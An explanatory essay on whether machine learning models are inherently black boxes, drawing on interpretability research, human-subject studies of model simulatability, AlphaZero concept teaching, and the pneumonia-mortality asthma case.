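# Are machine learning models inherently black boxes? Simple models as rivals and copies of neural networks

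## What it means to call a model a black box

In machine learning, a black box is a model that people cannot follow from input to output, either because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complex to understand even with full access. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) used the term for both cases. The term has spread well beyond computer science because lenders and courts use models to help decide who gets a loan or bail, and the people affected want to know why.

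People often say that this opacity is an unavoidable result of what machine learning does well. *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*, a 2023 Quanta Magazine interview with Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, opens with the claim that models find patterns too deep for human brains, so a model that people could open up and understand "would be useless". Rudin has spent much of her career disputing this. To judge who is right, we first need to know what is inside a model and what would count as understanding it.

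### A loan model written two ways

A machine learning model is a formula or procedure that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction. Each kind of fact is called a feature. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights, which a training algorithm changes until the predictions fit the known outcomes of past cases.

Imagine a bank that wants to predict whether applicants will repay. It has three features: yearly income and existing debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and the number of late payments in the past year. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

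score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 4 × late payments

The bank approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant who earns $60,000, owes $20,000 and has paid late once scores 12 − 6 − 4 = 2, and gets the loan. The weights are easy to read. Another $10,000 of debt lowers any applicant's score by three points.

A decision tree instead uses a series of yes-or-no questions, where each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. For example, if the applicant has paid late more than once, the verdict is to refuse. If not, the next question is whether the debt exceeds half the income.

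A neural network puts intermediate steps, called hidden units, between the features and the score. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of the features and passes the result on if it is positive; otherwise it passes on zero. A further set of weights then combines the units. With two hidden units, the bank's model might look like this:

unit A = income − debt − 2 × late payments (or 0, if that is negative)

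unit B = 2 × debt + late payments − income (or 0, if that is negative)

score = 3 × unit A − 2 × unit B − 4

For the same applicant, unit A comes to 2 and unit B to 0, so the score is again 2. Adding $10,000 of debt lowers unit A to 1 and raises unit B to 1, and the score falls by five points, to −3. The next $10,000 lowers the score by another seven points. For somebody who earns $100,000, owes $20,000 and has never paid late, an extra $10,000 of debt lowers it by only three. So no single number describes the effect of debt on this network's score. The effect depends on which units are active, and that depends on all three features.

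This is the reason for using a network. Debt may really be more dangerous for people with low incomes, and the linear score cannot express that. The same flexibility makes large networks hard to understand. A patient reader can work through two hidden units by hand, but a network with 100 features and 1,000 hidden units has more than 100,000 weights, and the effect of any one feature can change with every unit that switches on or off.

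### Why a useful model might have to be opaque

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a serious argument for the blunt version of the claim, as applied to the largest current models. The weights of such a model fill terabytes. If its behaviour could be condensed into a paragraph, that would suggest that a vastly smaller model could do the same job and that nobody had needed the big one. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules existed for recognising pedestrians in images, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". They argue that much of a model's bulk deals with unusual cases that no simple rule gets right, so a short summary leaves out the cases where risks often arise. People are not much better at explaining their own behaviour; a driver, for example, often cannot say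 why she took one parking space and not the one beside it.

The argument is good when the task needs a complex model, but a model's size is weak evidence that the task needs one. A bank could train a model with 100,000 weights to assess loans when three weights would have been enough.

The statistician Leo Breiman made the general case much earlier, in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001). He described two cultures in his profession. One, which he estimated included 98% of statisticians, assumed that a fairly simple formula had generated the data and tried to estimate it. The other treated the source of the data as unknown and judged models only by how well they predicted new cases. Breiman sided with the second, but he thought its approach meant giving up some interpretability. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. A random forest, his own method,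 grows many trees with some randomness in each and lets them vote. On a test of recognising letters of the alphabet, a single tree got 12.4% of cases wrong and a forest got 3.4%. Since nobody can trace a vote among 100 trees, he gave forests an F for interpretability. He concluded that in prediction, accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict", and called this the Occam dilemma, after the old maxim that simpler is better.

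One of the published replies came from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the firm Fair Isaac. He had built a readable scorecard that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman answered that this was an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that it is the norm for at least one large class of problems. When the data come as a table and the outcomes are noisy, meaning that two people with identical records can have different outcomes, very small models predict about as well as complicated ones. Rudin grants that enormously complex networks dominate on images and language, where this noise is absent, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. She also thinks Breiman had the wrong simple models in mind, namely linear formulas and trees grown by a 1984 method that did not try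 to find the best tree overall.

Breiman's own results fit her division fairly well. Forests removed nearly three-quarters of the errors in recognising letters, where the right answer is seldom in doubt, but only reduced the error rate on a diabetes dataset from 25.3% to 24.2%. So both sides expect complex models to do better at recognising images. They disagree about tables of records, which are mostly what lenders and courts have.

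### Secrecy, training and scale

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three reasons people call algorithms opaque. A company or government may hide the algorithm on purpose. The algorithm may be open to inspection, but reading it takes technical training that most people lack. Or its scale and form may prevent even an expert who has all the code and weights from understanding it. It helps to keep these reasons apart because their remedies have little in common.

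Secrecy can make almost any model a black box. If the bank keeps its three-term score secret, an applicant knows no more about it than about a network with a billion weights. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) assumes that companies will want such secrecy, since a competitor who sees enough decisions and reasons can rebuild the model. The paper proposes giving reasons that are true to the model but narrower than its actual rule. For example, a lender that refuses everyone with an income below 5,000 could tell a 19-year-old that he was refused because his income was below 5,000 and he was 20 or under. In defence, the paper argues that the lender could have split its rule into one for the young and one for everyone else without changing any decisions. This is logically correct, but the 19-year-old may well believe that his age counted against him.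 The model itself is simple, so a court could end the opacity by ordering the lender to publish it.

Lack of training is even easier to deal with. A borrower who has never seen a negative weight may not understand the linear score, but a bank clerk can explain it in a sentence or two.

For a large model, neither disclosure nor translation is enough. All nine numbers of the little loan network are printed above, and it still takes some work to say what the network does with debt. The people who make large models face the same difficulty. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts these models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. When a language model summarises a document, its developers can see all of its weights, "vast matrices of billions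 of numbers", but they lack an account of what the weights do and do not know, at any precise level, why the model chose one word over another.

Only this kind of opacity is relevant to whether machine learning models are inherently black boxes. A secret rule list is not evidence that people cannot understand the patterns in the data.

### Following the whole and following the parts

Even an expert with full access to a model can understand it in one way but not in another. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he offered some definitions. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive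 meaning of its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. For instance, mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for modern networks.

A model can have one of these without the other. In a linear model with 5,000 terms, every weight still means what it did in the loan score, a number of points per unit of the feature, but nobody can hold the sum in mind or check it by hand in a reasonable time. Anyone can compute the two-unit network's output for any applicant in under a minute, yet it is hard to say what unit B stands for. It might pass for a rough measure of financial strain, but nothing in the training required it to be one. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves. If they grow large enough, a compact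 network may be easier to follow.

He also notes that a decision tree may have thousands of branches and still need only a dozen questions to settle any one case, so a person can follow each decision without understanding the whole tree. That is enough for an applicant who wants to know why she was refused, but a regulator checking for discrimination needs to understand the entire tree.

Decomposability also has weaknesses. It requires meaningful features, and analysts who want a linear model to perform as well as a network often give it heavily processed features that lack clear meaning. The weights can also mislead. Lipton observes that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features for old age or weak immunity. A reader could wrongly conclude from a positive weight that vaccines cause flu.

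*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's definitions to sort the models it compares, and it limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can take in each tree as a whole. Lipton did not specify what counts as "reasonable time", remarking only that human capacity is limited enough to keep disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude. Only experiments on people can narrow that range.

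### Explanations that come after training

An interpretable model is one whose designers kept its form simple enough for people to follow, such as a short rule list or a sum of a few terms. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training, without simplifying the model. In their 2021 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and five colleagues complain that the literature confuses the two so badly that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa.

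Breiman's essay contains an early post-hoc explanation. He had records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 features each, and wanted to predict who would die. Logistic regression, a linear model that turns its score into a probability, got 17.4% of held-out patients wrong. A random forest got 12.3% wrong. To find out which features the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the patients and measured how much the errors rose. Two features stood out, and they were near-duplicates of each other. He then ran logistic regression on one of them alone, and its error rate was 15.7%, lower than with all 19. The explanation did not make the forest any simpler, but it led to a one-feature model with an error rate 3.4 percentage points higher than the forest's, a difference of about five patients in 155. Breiman took this to show that accurate black boxes give better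 information than simple models do. One could equally say that he had used the black box to find a better simple model.

Another way to explain a complex model after training is to copy it with a surrogate, a simpler model trained to reproduce its outputs. The test of a surrogate is its fidelity, or how closely its outputs agree with those of the model it copies. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which is how often a model's outputs agree with what happened in the world. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that engineers also use "surrogate" for a fast stand-in for a slow physical simulation, and those stand-ins are often black boxes themselves.

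A surrogate can have perfect fidelity and poor accuracy. Suppose the bank uses its linear score as a surrogate for the two-unit network and runs both on four past borrowers. The scores are in brackets.

| Income, debt, late payments | Network | Linear surrogate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000, $20,000, 1 | approve (2) | approve (2) | repaid |
| $100,000, $20,000, 0 | approve (20) | approve (14) | defaulted |
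| $30,000, $30,000, 0 | refuse (−10) | refuse (−3) | repaid |
| $50,000, $20,000, 2 | refuse (−6) | refuse (−4) | defaulted |

The surrogate's decisions match the network's for all four borrowers. Both models are wrong about the second and third, so each has an accuracy of two out of four, the same as the average for coin flips. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) makes the general point that fidelity measures alignment with a learned model, not with whatever produced the data. If a bank reported "100% agreement", the figure would correctly describe how well the surrogate copies the network, but it wouldn't show whether either model judges borrowers correctly.

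Fidelity also depends on which cases are compared. If we add a fifth borrower who earns $40,000, owes $10,000 and has paid late once, the linear score is 1, an approval, but the network's is −1, a refusal, and fidelity drops to four out of five. Most of the first four borrowers were well away from the line between approval and refusal, where the models agree more easily. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a related effect in surrogates fitted to explain a single case, which agreed with the original model markedly less well near that case than across the wider neighbourhood used to score them. An applicant who narrowly missed a loan is close to the line, so average fidelity across other applicants may be a poor guide to their case.

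## Apartment prices: how many variables people can follow

Whether someone can follow a model depends partly on how much they can keep in mind at once, which psychologists have been measuring since the 1950s. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) brought together findings that people can repeat back about seven unrelated digits and can tell apart about seven categories when judging something on a single scale. Miller was wary of reading much into the number and suspected "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

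Nelson Cowan, another psychologist, later lowered the estimate. When experimenters keep people from grouping items or drawing on long-term memory, the limit is about four, give or take one, according to a summary of his work in *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*.

These experiments mostly measured how many separate items people could remember. The reader of a model usually has the features on the page and needs to work out how they combine, so the experiments don't show that a readable model is limited to four or seven features.

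### Why interactions are harder than sums

Suppose a second bathroom adds $100,000 to the price of any apartment. A buyer can then say what the bathroom is worth without knowing anything else about the place. Now suppose it adds $150,000 to an apartment with three bedrooms but only $50,000 to an apartment with one. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one variable depends on another. If the gap in the bathroom's value between large and small apartments is wider in new buildings than in old ones, the interaction is three-way. If that difference between new and old buildings also depends on whether a subway stop is nearby, it is four-way. Even with two options for each variable, a chart of a four-way interaction needs 16 bars, and a five-way one needs 32.

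Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, gave people charts of this kind. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). Each had to complete a partly written description to match a set of bar graphs. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. One participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The researchers concluded that four variables are about the most people can relate to one another at once.

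Halford's team chose interactions because people cannot easily break them into smaller problems. A linear model is a sum, so people can read it one term at a time, and extra terms make the work longer but not much harder. Additive models, which replace each weight with a curve, can have many features and remain readable for the same reason. The small loan network, however, has a three-way interaction between debt, income and late payments, a size that Halford's participants could usually manage. A network with 100 features could have interactions among far more than four of them, although it may not have learned any that large.

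Halford went further and told his university that if the world had five dimensions, we would not be able to understand it. The experiment does not support that, and mathematicians routinely work with five-dimensional spaces by writing equations and dealing with one part at a time. His practical warning that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simpler version of the task, with fewer variables, is more plausible. He said this is a particular problem when circumstances combine in unusual ways.

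### A price model with two features or eight

The most direct way to find out whether people can follow a model is to show it to them and ask what it will predict. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did this in four experiments with 3,800 people, whom they recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with a linear model to help them. One version of the model used two features:

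price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these numbers and added terms for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distance from the subway and from a school. Some participants saw the weights, or coefficients, and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. For the ordinary apartments, the researchers picked cases where both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in behavior between the groups had to come from how the model looked on the screen.

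In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, where they saw the model's predicted price and then the real one. For each of 12 new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. A fifth group had no model.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions, as anyone who favours simple models would expect. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen the two weights made estimates closer to the model's price even before they saw that price, apparently because they had learned the rule.

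The group that saw all eight weights was the worst at guessing the model's predictions, behind even the people who saw no weights. The researchers had not predicted this and found it only when they went back over the data, but it happened again in their second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten to bring them closer to ordinary American ones. So people may not read a sum one term at a time, even though they can. Participants could have found the exact answer with eight multiplications and a running total, but they were earning a flat $2.50 for the whole session. One weight may also have confused them, because it lowered the price for each additional room to correct for what the model had already added for bedrooms and bathrooms. Like the weight on vaccination in Lipton's flu example, this number is easy to misread on its own.

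Understanding the model also did not lead people to follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, the estimates of people who saw the clear two-feature model were about as far from its predictions as those of people who saw the eight-feature black box. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so there could have been a smaller one. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the clear model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the second experiment found no significant difference in confidence. On ordinary apartments, every group with a model was more accurate than the group without one, and people would have been more accurate still, on average, if they had copied the model's price.

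A third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a different measure of the model's influence. Participants priced all 12 apartments alone, then revised their estimates after seeing the model's. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model's estimate. For example, someone who began at $800,000, saw a prediction of $1.2 million and changed to $1 million moved half the distance. Again, there was no significant difference between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Attributing the black box's predictions to a "Human Expert" instead of a model made no significant difference either.

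### The one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments in each of these tests were odd ones, which the researchers included to see whether people would catch the model making a mistake. The odder had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model prices it like this:

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model would price the same apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000, at $350,000 each, and bring this one-bedroom home close to the $1.58 million that the model predicted for a two-bedroom apartment of 1,140 square feet. In real sales, extra bathrooms usually come with extra bedrooms, so the $350,000 probably reflects more than the bathroom. The value of a third bathroom depends on the number of bedrooms. The model has no term for this interaction, which keeps it easy to read but makes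 it get this apartment's price wrong.

The researchers had invented one of the two unusual apartments, so it had no true price. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million for it.

In both the first and the second experiment, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who did not, even though seeing "$350,000 per bathroom" gave them what they needed to spot the problem. The evidence was less clear for the two-bathroom apartment. Both groups strayed about equally far from the model's prediction, but those who saw the weights made larger errors against the real price. People with no model did better on that apartment than people with one.

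The difference disappeared in the third experiment, which suggested two possible causes. In the first two experiments, participants made their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who knew the weights had guessed the prediction well, so the number they saw was too high. Those who didn't know the weights had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. In the third experiment, participants instead saw an earlier estimate they had made before they knew anything about the model. The other possible cause was that the weights took up people's attention, so they failed to notice there was only one bedroom.

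The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, tested this second idea. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. When they reached an odd apartment, half the participants saw a message in red telling them that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account. Without the message, those who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices, so the guess left on the screen cannot have been the only cause. With the message, people moved further from the model's prices, and seeing the weights no longer made a difference on the 726-square-foot apartment. On an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a smaller gap remained that could have been due to chance.

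This fits the idea that the weights overloaded people, but the experiment did not measure what they noticed. Perhaps people instead accepted the $1.5 million because they could see the formula behind it and took that as a justification. The red message could have undone that effect too. Overload is the better explanation, though, because if the formula's apparent justification were the main cause, people should also have followed the clear model more closely on ordinary apartments, and they did not.

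Readable weights were still useful to the researchers, who relied on them to design the odd apartments. They saw that the model put an unreasonable value on bathrooms and worked out what sort of apartment would expose this, which they say would have been much harder with a black box. But they were looking for the model's weak points, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. The results count against showing every user the weights by default and assuming that they will then notice mistakes. The researchers suggest that a system could instead flag unusual cases, ask people for their own estimate first, and show the weights only on request. They also acknowledge that they tested members of the public on a single kind of model. Estate agents, who know what a one-bedroom apartment is worth, might have noticed the third bathroom at once.

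### Do correct explanations help people predict a model?

The apartment model was simple enough to show in full. With a complex model, people usually get a post-hoc explanation, such as a heatmap that highlights the parts of the input that mattered most. Researchers often score such explanations by how accurately they reflect the model, assuming that more accurate explanations help people understand it better.

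Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this assumption on 200 people. They invented the data and the AI, so they knew what each decision depended on. Participants looked at a line graph with part of it highlighted and predicted whether the AI would call it Class A or Class B. They had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 without. The graphs had no real-world meaning, so general knowledge couldn't help. For one group, the highlighting covered exactly the stretch of the graph that decided the class. For the other three, the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%.

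People predicted the AI less accurately when the highlighting was 70% correct than when it was 100% correct. Dropping from 70% to 55% did not reduce their accuracy further, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So a method that raises its score from 55% to 70% may not help its users. Even when the highlighting was completely correct, only some participants did well above chance. A few predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used. Predicting a model's decisions and explaining how it works are evidently different skills, and simulatability tests measure only the first.

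A smaller study found a similar gap between what people liked and what helped them. *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025) compared three models that predict whether a student will succeed at the next exercise. Two interpretable models gave an explicit estimate of the student's ability, and the third, a neural network, did not. When a computer chose the exercises, simulated students reached mastery after six exercises with the interpretable models and after a median of 14 with the network. The researchers then had 12 teachers choose the exercises, telling them they were teaching space travel to camels so that they would not rely on what they knew about a subject. The teachers rated the interpretable models as more usable and trustworthy, but their simulated students needed about as many exercises whichever model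 they used. Teachers also stopped before the student had mastered the skills in 16% and 5% of runs with the two interpretable models, compared with 3% for the network, though these percentages are rough because there were only 12 teachers. The network's advice had been much worse when a computer followed it, so the teachers must have been using something besides the model, perhaps the student's record of successes and failures, also on the screen.

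Studies like these are slow and expensive, so some researchers have replaced the human participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is risky. In the paper's tests, a language model read a text and predicted how another program, a text classifier, had labelled it. For example, the classifier might have labelled a short biography as that of a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. The idea is that an explanation of the classifier that improves the language model's predictions would help a person too.

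But a language model can recognise a dentist's biography without any explanation. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier classified half of them correctly and half incorrectly. A language model that ignored the classifier and always gave the true answer would therefore agree with it 50% of the time. On several datasets, language models that had seen neither explanations nor examples of the classifier's decisions agreed with it more than 70% of the time. They must have matched at least 40% of its mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both. Explanations added little to these scores in most tests.

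An earlier remedy was to replace category names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues then tried an explanation that revealed only that Class_0 meant "surgeon". It scored highest of all the explanations they compared, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. People also bring outside knowledge to such tests, which is why Baer and colleagues used meaningless graphs, but language models have far more information about the usual test tasks than most participants do. Even if a language model used an explanation properly, we still wouldn't know whether the explanation was short enough for a person to follow.

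### Learning bigger chunks

There is a good case against treating four variables as a fixed limit on what people can understand. The limits apply to chunks, meaning groups of items that a person treats as one, and people can learn new chunks. Miller made this point in 1956, when he wrote that we manage to stretch the bottleneck by organising what we take in. Most people would struggle to repeat 12 random digits, but *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is four chunks for someone who knows the emergency number and James Bond. Chunks can also contain other chunks. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) describes paragraphs as built from phrases, phrases from words, words from letters and letters from strokes.

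Experiments on memory support this. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes a study in which people who could not silently rehearse a list remembered about three chunks from it, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned to associate, so those who had learned the pairs remembered about twice as many words.

With practice, people learn to group several pieces of information into one chunk. Where a beginner at chess sees a king, a rook and three pawns, an experienced player sees a castled king. Similarly, a loan officer who thinks in terms of the ratio of debt to income has turned two interacting features into one, which leaves room for others. But the chunk hides its parts, so a ratio of one half looks the same whether the applicant earns $20,000 or $200,000.

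For a neural network, the question is whether its internal quantities correspond to anything people could learn to treat as a unit. The same question applies to the active neurons in a language model, whose number matters less if people can group them. The best test so far comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in the program that human players did not have and to teach them to grandmasters.

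AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, 16,384 of them in the layers the researchers used. When choosing a move, AlphaZero also searches many possible continuations and selects some over others. The researchers looked for a set of weights on those numbers, with as many zeros as possible, that made the weighted sum at every step of the selected continuation at least as high as in the rejected ones. Each set of weights that met this condition was a candidate concept. They then tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples and apply it to new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not account for them consistently better than human games did.

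The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the pupils as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, with no description of the ideas behind them, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

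All four did better after the teaching. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before it and 24 of 51 afterward. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle illustrates a concept they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in front of the king. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen later and still come out ahead. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. On another concept, which involved gaining space on the board when behind in material, a grandmaster found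 the right move in a puzzle before the teaching but missed one after it.

With four people, the study can show that something is possible but not how common it is. If even one grandmaster learned an idea that only AlphaZero had, then people can understand at least some of what a network discovers. The scores make this likely but do not settle it, because no comparison group took both sets of puzzles without the teaching in between. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answer was usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and call the study a proof of concept, though they think players at this level look for unexpected moves anyway. They did run a comparison when teaching the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned less from randomly chosen positions. A similar comparison with people would be useful.

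Many of the discarded concepts were already familiar or fitted only a single position, so we can't infer from the small share that survived what share people could learn. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already been taught successfully to a machine, and even after the lesson they matched AlphaZero in slightly fewer than half of the new puzzles.

It is also unclear how well the grandmasters understood what they had learned. The researchers had trouble putting the concepts into words and warned that their descriptions might not capture them fully. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an article by the journalist Grace Huckins that makes the same point about the grandmasters and adds that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Scientists would also be dissatisfied with a method they could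 use but not explain to their colleagues. Similarly, a loan officer might learn from enough examples to predict which applicants a network will refuse, but still be unable to give any of them a reason.

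## Pneumonia deaths: a readable model that exposed a dangerous pattern

In the 1990s, doctors and computer scientists had to decide whether to let a neural network that nobody could explain influence the care of pneumonia patients. Their project, Cost-Effective Health Care, was based at the University of Pittsburgh and aimed to identify patients who could safely recover at home. Home treatment is much cheaper, and it is also safer for low-risk patients because hospitals have their own dangers.

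Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. Each record had 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Since the aim was to decide who could be sent home, they used each model to identify the patients at lowest risk and counted how many of those had died. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. The models' error rates differed by at most one percentage point, but their sizes differed much more. The neural network had about 600 weights, while one version of logistic regression needed only nine features and ten weights.

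The network had a clearer lead on a second set of records. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues studied 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home, and predicted death, severe complications or emergency admission to intensive care. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient who had a bad outcome a higher risk than a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.828 when trained on fewer patients, and the researchers suspected that the way they chose its features had lowered its score. A list of 35 readable rules scored 0.851, and the difference between it and the network could have been due to chance.

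The 2005 paper also makes the best case for using the most accurate model available. Doctors had admitted 406 of the 686 test patients to hospital. The network would have admitted 292 and sent 394 home. Five of those 394 had a bad outcome, the same number as among the 280 patients doctors had treated at home. The researchers estimated that following the network could save American emergency departments about $1.5 billion a year. But the estimate assumes that the 132 of those 394 patients who had been treated in hospital would have done just as well at home.

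### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project never used its neural networks on patients. The paper describes them as the project's most accurate models, and Rich Caruana had worked on them himself. A different model, a program that learned rules, revealed the problem.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how the program first generated a large set of rules, such as "if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, the risk is low". It then chose a subset, treating some mistakes as worse than others. When calling a patient who died "low risk" counted 30 times as much as the opposite mistake, the chosen rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group. Of those, 15 had died, or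 about 1%, which was the death rate the project's doctors considered acceptable.

On one of the project's datasets, the program learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the pattern to decide who could go home would have withheld that care from patients with asthma who needed it.

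All 14,199 patients had been in hospital, so Cooper's team had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying there would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption, which fails here, and noted that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, which would be unethical.

Caruana and colleagues had no doubt that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. The project could have dealt with it, for instance by retraining them without the asthma patients. But they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received faster treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. Using the rules to find and correct the network's problems might not have been enough, because a network that was more accurate than the rules might have learned patterns that were not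 in the rules. The project went ahead with logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but a person could change the weight it gave to asthma.

Readable predictions did prove useful. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) used data from the same 14,199 patients to derive a rule that sorts people into five risk classes. The 2005 paper reports that the model behind this rule also predicted deaths well among the 2,287 patients in the second set of records.

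### A sum of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and his new colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with an additive model. As well as a curve for each feature, it had terms for some pairs of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the patient's probability of dying. The left-hand side is the log odds, which have no upper or lower limit, so the terms on the right can add up to any value. β₀ is a baseline, the same for every patient. Each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for two features, which a reader can view as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

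A score of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. The age curve adds about 0.35 for an 86-year-old and subtracts about 0.27 for someone under 50. If a patient's other terms cancel out, the risk is therefore about 14% at 86 and 8% at 40. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise a 10% risk to at least 23%. The paired term for age and cancer shows that risk rises with age among patients without cancer but is highest for the youngest among those with cancer, probably because childhood cancers differ from adult cancers.

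The training method, called boosting, builds the curves from many small corrections. All the curves start flat, so every patient has the same score. The algorithm takes one feature, such as age, and fits a very small decision tree that uses only that feature to predict the remaining errors. The tree might show that the model underestimates the risk for people over 70. The algorithm adds a fraction of that correction to the age curve and goes on to the next feature. After many rounds, the corrections add up to a detailed curve for each feature.

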